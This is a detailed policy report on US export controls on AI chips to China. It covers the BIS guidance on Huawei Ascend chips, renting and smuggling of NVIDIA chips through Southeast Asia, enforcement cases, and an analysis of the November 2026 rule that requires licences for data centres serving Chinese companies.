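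BIS at first went further and announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but it soon replaced this with a warning about the risk. The guidance exempted companies that obtain a chip only to test or take it apart. It named the three Ascend models as examples but applied to any Chinese-designed chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds, which the Ascend 950 does.

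China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who followed the American guidance might be breaking Chinese law. A multinational company with data centres in both countries could therefore face penalties whichever government it obeyed. The guidance had little visible effect inside China. Chinese companies kept buying Ascends, and BIS has few means of punishing a company that does no business abroad. The guidance was a greater deterrent in other countries. When a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using Ascend chips a week later, her ministry withdrew the statement within a day. But Huawei had few chips to spare for export.

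### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would force allied countries to tighten their own controls on the machines that Chinese chip factories need. American toolmakers have complained for years that foreign competitors can sell China equipment that they cannot. For example, Tokyo Electron can sell China types of etching tools that Lam cannot.

Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, reported in late November that the Dutch government opposes the act, considering it excessive and harmful to European industry. The Dutch have an obvious commercial interest because the Netherlands is home to ASML, the largest maker of lithography machines. But the United States needs their cooperation, since ASML's machines require regular service from its engineers. The American complaint also has some merit, because if a Japanese tool does the same job, banning the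 American one would reduce Lam's sales without reducing CXMT's memory production.

Congressional negotiators included the act in the 2027 defence bill, whose text they released on 8 December 2026. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI, citing Bloomberg, reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days with bipartisan support.

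### Have the controls helped or hurt China's chip industry?

Critics of the controls can point to Huawei's sales. Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling NVIDIA's in China, although he acknowledged that figures for NVIDIA were hard to collect (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). His claim may depend on whether he counted the more than a million NVIDIA gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies had bought in a year. But the market is clearly shifting toward Chinese suppliers. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng 2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate the country's AI server market as NVIDIA retreats.

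More sales give Huawei more money for research and more developers to find and fix faults in its software. Epoch AI is otherwise sceptical of Huawei's prospects, but thinks this feedback could realistically help the company improve faster than its hardware specifications suggest. An academic at the National University of Singapore, quoted in an article that Senator Banks's office (2026) reposted, expected that state investment and pressure to buy Chinese memory would create a "self-reinforcing cycle", though one that geopolitics would always slow.

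*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to early 2027, and that CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of DRAM. These are company announcements in a friendly newspaper, and CXMT's new chips are for phones and computers, not AI accelerators. Still, the announcements show an industry that is investing and moving quickly.

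The controls have also steered that investment. About 20 Chinese companies are expanding into advanced packaging because they cannot get the equipment to make finer circuits, according to *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026). Huawei plans to stack processor dies using bonding machines that China can still import without a US licence. It has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030.

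The evidence that the controls hold China back comes from what its factories can make. TSMC produced Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019 on a 7-nanometre process. Seven years later Huawei relies on SMIC for a process of roughly the same class, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5 to 7 nanometres until the end of the decade. It estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind NVIDIA's and will still be that far behind in 2030. Chinese makers also raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 per cent within two months in 2026 because of the cost of memory, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). The controls are only part of the reason, because memory is scarce worldwide, but a Chinese company that cannot legally buy from the three main suppliers is worse off than its competitors.

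Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different controls. Restrictions on finished chips create demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on tools, foundry services and HBM limit how many it can supply. Huang's argument that a closed market protects Huawei would be much stronger if the US government restricted only finished chips. With both kinds of restriction in place, Huawei can sell everything it makes and still not meet its customers' demand, as their orders for millions of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 cards suggest.

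Beijing set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 and CXMT was founded in 2016, years before the first AI chip rule, so critics cannot credit the controls with all of China's effort. The controls probably made an existing programme more urgent and gave it captive customers. Through 2026, the shortage of tools and memory has most likely hurt China's chip industry more than the protected market has helped it.

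Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from domestic supply in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028 as CXMT expands. Over the same period, it expects NVIDIA's advantage in processing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from about 3 times to 9 times. Huawei would therefore still make only about 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028, around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's output. Even in an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents.

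These forecasts depend heavily on CXMT's yields, which nobody outside the company knows. They also haven't really been tested yet, because foreign dies and stockpiled memory supported Huawei's production in 2025 and part of 2026. Huawei will first have to manage mostly without them in 2027.

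## 2025 to October 2026: chips rented abroad or smuggled

While Huawei was short of memory and Beijing was delaying the H200, Chinese companies could still rent NVIDIA's best chips in other countries. Renting needed no US licence until 19 November 2026. Other chips reached China illegally. Researchers usually measure both rented and smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, which count only processing power, so they understate how useful chips such as the H200 are for generating text.

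### Why renting was legal

The legal position came from letters in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered companies' questions. In October 2008, a company asked whether the export rules covered cloud computing, in which customers send data to someone else's computers and get the results back. BIS (2009) replied that the rules did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

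BIS counts it as an export when a provider sends a customer controlled software or unpublished technical documents. It also bars Americans from providing a service that they know will help certain countries build missiles, or help anyone build chemical or biological weapons. But providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

DeButts (2014), a lawyer, counts three such opinions. The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), applied the same reasoning to people abroad who use software on an American server without downloading it.

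These letters became far more important after BIS restricted AI chips in 2022. A Shanghai company could not import an H100, but it could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The chips had to reach the data centre legally, so their owner could not be a Chinese company or its subsidiary. In May 2025 BIS warned sellers and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained legal. Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

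### Data centres in Southeast Asia

One of the largest suppliers was Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. It installed NVIDIA servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips worth $4.6 billion or more, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

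Megaspeed could buy the chips without a licence only because it counted as a Singaporean company. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba had lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. BIS's test can be hard for a seller to apply in such a case, because these reported ties don't prove that Megaspeed had a Chinese headquarters or parent.

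In a smaller but better documented case, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Export controls would have barred NVIDIA from selling INF Tech these chips in Shanghai. At 72 Blackwell chips per rack, the purchase comes to 2,304 chips with an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, more than two and a half times that of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. INF Tech said it did no military research.

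One drawback of renting chips abroad is having to move the training data. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 4.8 petabytes of it on 60 hard drives. Sending that much over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than six weeks. The finished model is much smaller and easy to send home.

The SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026) gave three reasons to allow this trade: American companies earn the profits, Chinese developers have slightly less reason to use domestic chips, and the US government can watch what they do and cut them off almost instantly. The last point was doubtful because, under the rules of the time, providers did not have to report their Chinese customers and BIS had no clear power to stop a rental. A customer that is cut off also keeps the models it has already trained.

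### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Renting chips abroad needed no licence, so it left no official record and all the figures are estimates. In the most widely reported study, from October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents that year and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The South China Morning Post reported the study, and ServerNews summarised it.

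The institute estimated China's total AI computing power by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented ones. It put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. On these figures, rented chips would make up 22 per cent of the total in 2026 and 32 per cent in 2027. The institute made its forecast before BIS restricted renting, when it was urging the government to do so.

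Other estimates of rented computing power are similar but uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit assumes that Chinese companies could rent all the capacity American AI developers had not rented. The lower figure is more likely, according to the analysis, if press reports of rentals are accurate. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input.

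Estimates of the total differ more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million, with 90 per cent confidence that it lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million. The Institute for Progress figure for 2026 is near the top of that range.

If the estimate of 1 million is right, Chinese companies were renting slightly more processing power in 2026 than Huawei was expected to produce that year. They could also rent Blackwell chips, which BIS would not license for China. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group expects the United States to have 6 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, or 12 times as much if the government stops unregulated renting, smuggling and H200 sales. China would thus lose about half of its supply,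 which is consistent with Grunewald's estimate.

### Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia freely, but its Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy them. The headquarters test, which required that licence, became uncertain in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Tech Times, some Chinese technology companies set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan that bought advanced chips, sometimes assuming that US controls did not apply.

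On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It warned that nothing now prevented Chinese companies from getting the most advanced chips. BIS responded on Sunday 31 May with guidance that sellers "must continue to obtain an export license" for customers covered by the headquarters test. The requirement applies to NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin chips and AMD's MI350X.

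The word "continue" implied that the test had never lapsed. Bloomberg reported that some Trump administration officials privately disagreed and spent the following week arguing over whether their policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used that gap to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

BIS has the stronger legal argument. The AI Diffusion Rule was still in the published regulations, and it required a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. If the rule had been void, the 2023 test should have applied again, and it also required a licence. But BIS had promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which by then contained the test. A seller who shipped chips before the guidance may therefore have broken the law, but would have had a reasonable excuse. Nobody has published how many chips these subsidiaries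 bought.

The guidance did not affect renting, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy chips through its Singapore subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a Singaporean owner.

### The review after Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI brought out in July 2026, came close to the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in benchmark tests. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining NVIDIA's best chips illegally and using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies access NVIDIA chips abroad, according to a Bloomberg report described in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

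Staff at an enforcement office were drawing up a list of countries with black markets that supply chips to China, and another of countries where Chinese companies rent chips. The second list was unusual for such an office because renting was legal. The Commerce Department had also shelved a draft rule that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

It was unclear whether BIS could regulate chip rentals, because Congress had written the agency's powers with the movement of goods in mind. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to settle this, but the Senate had not. The bill would bring some remote use of chips under export control law and require providers to check who their customers are, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia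 Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that by November, Chinese companies were rushing to rent chips before Congress could act.

Around the same time, NVIDIA itself began requiring its cloud partners to have at least 51 per cent non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If the quota applies to computing power, a partner with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies. The quota would be a serious obstacle for a company such as Megaspeed, whose business depended on Chinese customers, but a minor one for a large international cloud company.

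### Prosecutions and official findings

In the largest smuggling case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia and that most of them ended up in China, but the only shipments to China they quantify are $510 million worth, sent in April and May 2025. Bloomberg identified the Southeast Asian company as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald notes that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

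The table shows four of the cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The quantities are allegations by authorities or journalists, except for Hao Global's, which comes from a plea agreement.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | US charges |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 | On the Entity List; denies smuggling |
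| Aperia (Singapore) | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | Chief executive charged; pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global (United States) | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |

The Megaspeed figure comes from an audit that NVIDIA carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request. NVIDIA found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. It later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". NVIDIA has not said how many chips it found on those visits. It told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

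Megaspeed has cited inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and NVIDIA as proof that it did nothing wrong, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). NVIDIA said it had stopped supplying Megaspeed in 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of NVIDIA chips after that, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

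The US began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after NVIDIA's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that plans to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stalled for months. The Justice Department later took over the case. On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any of them had done so. BIS now presumes denial of any application to supply them.

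Days later, Bloomberg traced a rack of restricted GB300s, a newer type of Blackwell chip, to a data centre in China linked to a former Megaspeed executive, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). This is strong evidence that some of NVIDIA's best chips reached China, but one rack is little help in estimating the total.

Public contracts show only a small part of the trade. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026.

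### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with 90 per cent confidence that the figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's total computing power at the time and roughly three quarters of the processing power of all the H200s BIS had approved by May 2026.

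Epoch AI combined two calculations of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first started from known cases, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, though the true share could be from 10 to 80 per cent. The second calculation multiplied the number of sellers in China by how many chips each sells, added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, and gave about 700,000.

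The detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The first calculation also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. If NVIDIA really did find all of Megaspeed's chips, the total for known cases falls to about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI allowed for this possibility in its range.

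ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. The similarity to Epoch AI's estimate is weaker support than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI used the same work in its second calculation.

### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

On 12 November 2026 SemiAnalysis published a higher figure, stating that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips had ended up in China, excluding chips that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt per chip.

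A complete server needs more power than that. A GB200 rack uses about 145 kilowatts for 72 chips, or 2 kilowatts each, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 745,000 of them, with the processing power of about 1.7 million H100s. If all the chips were H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts each, the same power would run about 1.2 million. The resulting range of 1.2 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range or just above it, but SemiAnalysis's figure also covers most of 2026.

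SemiAnalysis bases the figure on its own model of chip production and deliveries, which it sells to subscribers. The firm says that more chips leave the factories than it can find in data centres outside China. In December Nanos and colleagues added public evidence from trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures.

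The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. SemiAnalysis argues that many of the imports must be AI servers because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each. This is persuasive, since few other servers cost so much. The firm values this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 350,000 chips, which need around 0.7 gigawatts. The public data therefore support less than half of the 1.5 gigawatts, even if all the money was spent on smuggled AI chips. The rest depends on earlier years and on private data that outsiders cannot check.

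NVIDIA does not appear to have answered the 1.5-gigawatt figure directly, but its general position has shifted. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. He resigned in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and returned as chief executive later that month. On 1 December he told two House committees under oath that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China, according to the senior Democrat on one of them, cited in *Jensen Huang's Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (Serrano, 2026). The session was closed, and Huang apparently gave few details.

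Huang then said that NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to China and that Megaspeed had not diverted any, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026). The newspaper saw a contradiction, but both statements can be true if other customers diverted the chips. Huang has not said publicly who those customers were or how many chips they sent.

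## November 2026: a licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to regulate the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under an interim final rule from BIS, anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if the data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the processing power of about 758 H100s. BIS also began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule as well. The interim final rule took effect immediately, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and can still change it.

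### Who wrote the rule

BIS released the text on 16 November, four days after Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Huang had admitted to a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. NVIDIA gave no specific reason for the resignation. Finance chief Colette Kress ran the company until Huang returned about two weeks later. Wall Street celebrated his reinstatement, according to Wong (2026) in *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*.

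Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But BIS's enforcement staff had been reviewing Chinese rentals since the summer, and lawyers described the rule as long-awaited, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. According to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*, The Information reported that NVIDIA had opposed wider regulation of foreign data centres, and suggested that the rule might be a sign that the company was losing influence in Washington.

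The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS gave no reason for the arrangement.

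### Who needs a licence, and for what

Under a new section of the regulations, 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold. The section applies to the chips themselves and does not simply declare that renting one out is an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule that way. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has greatly narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely abandoning it.

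This approach keeps BIS closer to its established powers, which concern the movement and use of goods. It also leaves a gap, because sending a chip from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Texas is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Chinese companies can therefore still use their own data centres in the United States from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues noted.

The licence requirement covers chips in 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory sold separately, and computers in 4A090 that contain such chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers related software and technology, and equipment with the same computing capability that BIS lists under other codes, such as those for encryption. The H20 is not powerful enough to fall under 3A090, so the new section does not apply to it.

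BIS uses its existing headquarters test to decide which customers are covered, so the rule treats companies headquartered in Macau and the other D:5 countries like Chinese ones. It covers both direct and indirect access. If a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s and lets a developer in Beijing use them, a licence is still needed.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the export rules. A server maker that ships to a Malaysian operator after reading about the operator's contract with Alibaba would have trouble claiming ignorance. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Those checks would uncover facts such as Alibaba's reported loan to Megaspeed.

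BIS will review applications case by case, which is more generous than its policy on sales. If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary tried to buy 2,000 B200s, BIS would presume denial, but it would review a Singaporean company's application to rent Alibaba the same chips without that presumption.

### Counting to 12 million

Only the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies counts towards the threshold, so an operator with 100,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to a Chinese customer without a licence under section 744.24. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that the low threshold covers almost any AI data centre. Almost all of them are large enough to exceed it, but an operator with few Chinese customers can stay below it.

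For H100s, the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

so an operator can rent out 757 without a licence but not 758. Most H100s come in servers of eight, which makes the practical maximum 94 complete servers. The table gives the same calculation for other chips, with the total memory bandwidth of the permitted number. Blackwell processors in a GB200 run slightly faster than the B200s in ordinary servers.

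| Chip | TPP | Chips within the threshold | Total memory bandwidth (million GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2.5 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 3.6 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | 2.7 |
| Blackwell processor in a GB200 | about 40,000 | 300 | 2.4 |

An operator could therefore rent out four complete GB200 NVL72 racks, which have 288 processors in total. The INF Tech deal in Indonesia involved 32 such racks.

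BIS used memory bandwidth to restrict chips in April 2025 and again in January 2026, but the new threshold counts only processing power. H200s therefore provide the most total memory bandwidth within the limit of 12,000,000 TPP, about 36 per cent more than B200s, though the B200 is individually the better chip. A Chinese company that wants to generate text within that limit would do well to rent the older H200s.

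Published descriptions of the rule differ on whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "companies" headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, but its fuller description refers to computing power for "an entity". Among law firms, Morrison Foerster uses the plural and Wiley the singular. If a data centre in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to each of two Chinese start-ups, each gets 7.9 million TPP and together they get 15.8 million. The operator needs a licence only if BIS counts their computing power together.

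The threshold seems more likely to apply to all these customers combined than to each one separately. Morrison Foerster treats it as a measure of access at a data centre, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve D:5 and Macau customers from those that serve everyone else, which treats those customers as one group. Separate counts would also be easier to evade, since a developer could spread its rentals over several companies. Neither point is conclusive, and the firm lists the threshold as a key issue for companies to raise in their comments. Meanwhile, a cautious operator will count all its Chinese customers together.

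### What a cluster below the threshold can do

DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s to train DeepSeek-V3. The H100 has the same processing power, so 758 of them would take

2,788,000 ÷ 758 = 3,678 hours

or about 153 days, compared with 57 days on DeepSeek's own 2,048 chips. This assumes that the developer uses the chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did. The H100's faster links might shorten the run a little. Three hundred Blackwell processors would take about as long, since they have the same aggregate TPP.

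A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on rented chips twice a year without anyone needing a licence. But DeepSeek-V3 was a leading model in December 2024, and the 153 days don't include the experiments a developer runs before the final training run. A team that has to wait five months to learn whether a design works will fall behind one that waits a few weeks.

How many people the same cluster could serve depends on what they ask for. The following estimate uses the model with 70 billion weights, at 8 bits each, from the earlier calculations of serving speed. An eight-chip H100 server can hold about 170 conversations of 10,000 tokens and write about 7,300 tokens per second at most. Suppose that real software reaches half this speed, and that demand over a whole day averages half of its peak. In a day of 86,400 seconds, the 94 servers then write

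94 × 7,300 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 86,400 = 14.8 billion tokens

At peak, they can handle about 16,000 conversations at once, at 21 tokens per second each. The table converts the daily total into a number of users.

| Kind of use | Tokens written per user per day | Users per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten short chatbot answers | 5,000 | 3 million |
| Ten answers with long reasoning | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| A coding agent that works for hours | 1,000,000 | 15,000 |

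These figures leave out the work of reading prompts, which matters most for coding agents because they read far more than they write. But H200s could serve about 50% more users because their memory is larger and faster. A model designed to use less memory would also help. DeepSeek-V3's KV cache, for example, takes up only about a fifth as much memory per token as the one assumed here.

The cluster is big enough for a start-up with a popular chatbot, but small for a company selling coding agents. Users have been moving from short answers towards agents, so a cluster at the threshold will serve fewer customers each year unless companies use chips more efficiently.

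### Linked data centres and divided workloads

BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres so that an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing its Chinese business between them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator has data centres in three cities and rents 400 H100s at each to Chinese companies, each site provides 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 19 million and the operator needs a licence.

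Critics can reply that a Chinese company could rent from several unrelated operators. This would work well for serving users, because each server answers requests on its own. By the estimate above, twenty unconnected sites could give short chatbot answers to 60 million users without any site exceeding the threshold.

Training is harder to divide because the chips have to combine their results at every step, though some methods let groups of chips train separately and exchange results only every few hundred steps. With 671 billion weights at 16 bits, each exchange sends about 1,340 gigabytes, which takes less than two minutes over a 100-gigabit line. A determined developer could use such a method across several sites, but connecting the sites to train one model looks very much like sharing resources and balancing workloads. This is difficult for BIS because the renter would have made the link,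 and the operators might not know about it.

The size of the rental market limits this kind of evasion. Chinese companies were renting an estimated one million H100-equivalents in 2026. To keep renting that many at 757 per site, they would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centres. The threshold therefore still lets Chinese companies serve some users from many small sites, but makes it hard for them to rent a large training cluster.

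### Later changes of use and foreign-made servers

The rule still applies if an operator finds Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Suppose a Thai company bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks and in 2027 decides to rent 1,000 of them to Baidu. The Thai company needs a licence because BIS counts the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips don't move. The same applies to a company that bought the chips second-hand. As Morrison Foerster explains, whoever has the chips is responsible, whether or not they took part in the original sale.

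BIS also limited the *de minimis* provision, under which a foreign-made product often falls outside US export controls if American parts make up only a small share of its value, commonly up to 25 per cent. Companies can't use the provision when they know the product is going to a data centre that needs a licence under section 744.24. A covered American chip therefore remains under control after a Malaysian factory builds it into a server, even if the rest of the server is Malaysian. The foreign direct product rule already has much the same effect for chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

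### The exception for recommender systems

Data centres do not need a licence under section 744.24 for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which video a social media user sees next. BIS says these "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. The exception could matter a lot to ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs one of the world's largest recommender systems.

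It also gives operators a new problem, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Companies increasingly build recommenders from the same kind of neural network as chatbots. An operator that rents out whole servers usually can't see what its customers run on them, so it would have to rely on a promise in the contract or monitor its customers more closely than most would accept.

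### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Sellers have until 21 December to complete qualifying shipments that were on their way on 19 November.

The threat of future restrictions probably reflects a weakness in BIS's legal position. If an operator bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and has rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since, nobody is exporting them, reselling them or changing their use, so it is not obvious which transaction needs a licence. BIS can more easily refuse to let that operator buy new chips, which is a serious penalty for a company that plans to expand.

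In the rule, BIS also commented on the legal status of such past arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls these comments significant but contestable. The objection is understandable, since operators had borrowed and built relying on BIS's own advice that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules. BIS describes the new requirement as "a logical extension of existing controls", since a Chinese company already needed a licence to buy the same chips. That is a good reason to change the policy, but it gives little support to the suggestion that operators who followed the old policy did something wrong.

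Operators have few ways to argue this in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review of agency decisions. They are more likely to raise it during the comment period.

Chinese companies rushed to rent chips before the rule appeared. The 90-day deadline limits what they gained, but a developer with 10,000 rented H100s could still use 21.6 million GPU-hours in that time, enough for more than seven training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

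### Five countries with their own licence requirement

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to advanced chips in any quantity, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Days before the release, The Information reported a draft list that also included South Africa and Norway, which had been one of the 18 trusted allies under the AI Diffusion Rule.

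BIS also restored its older licence requirements for a wider group of countries, which had included Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. For most other places, such as Poland, the worldwide requirement that had existed on paper since January 2025 is gone, and a seller needs a licence only if a Chinese company is buying the chips or will use them above the threshold.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the requirement for the five countries, as long as the seller files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft can therefore receive B200s for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so Microsoft would need a licence to rent those B200s to Chinese companies above the threshold.

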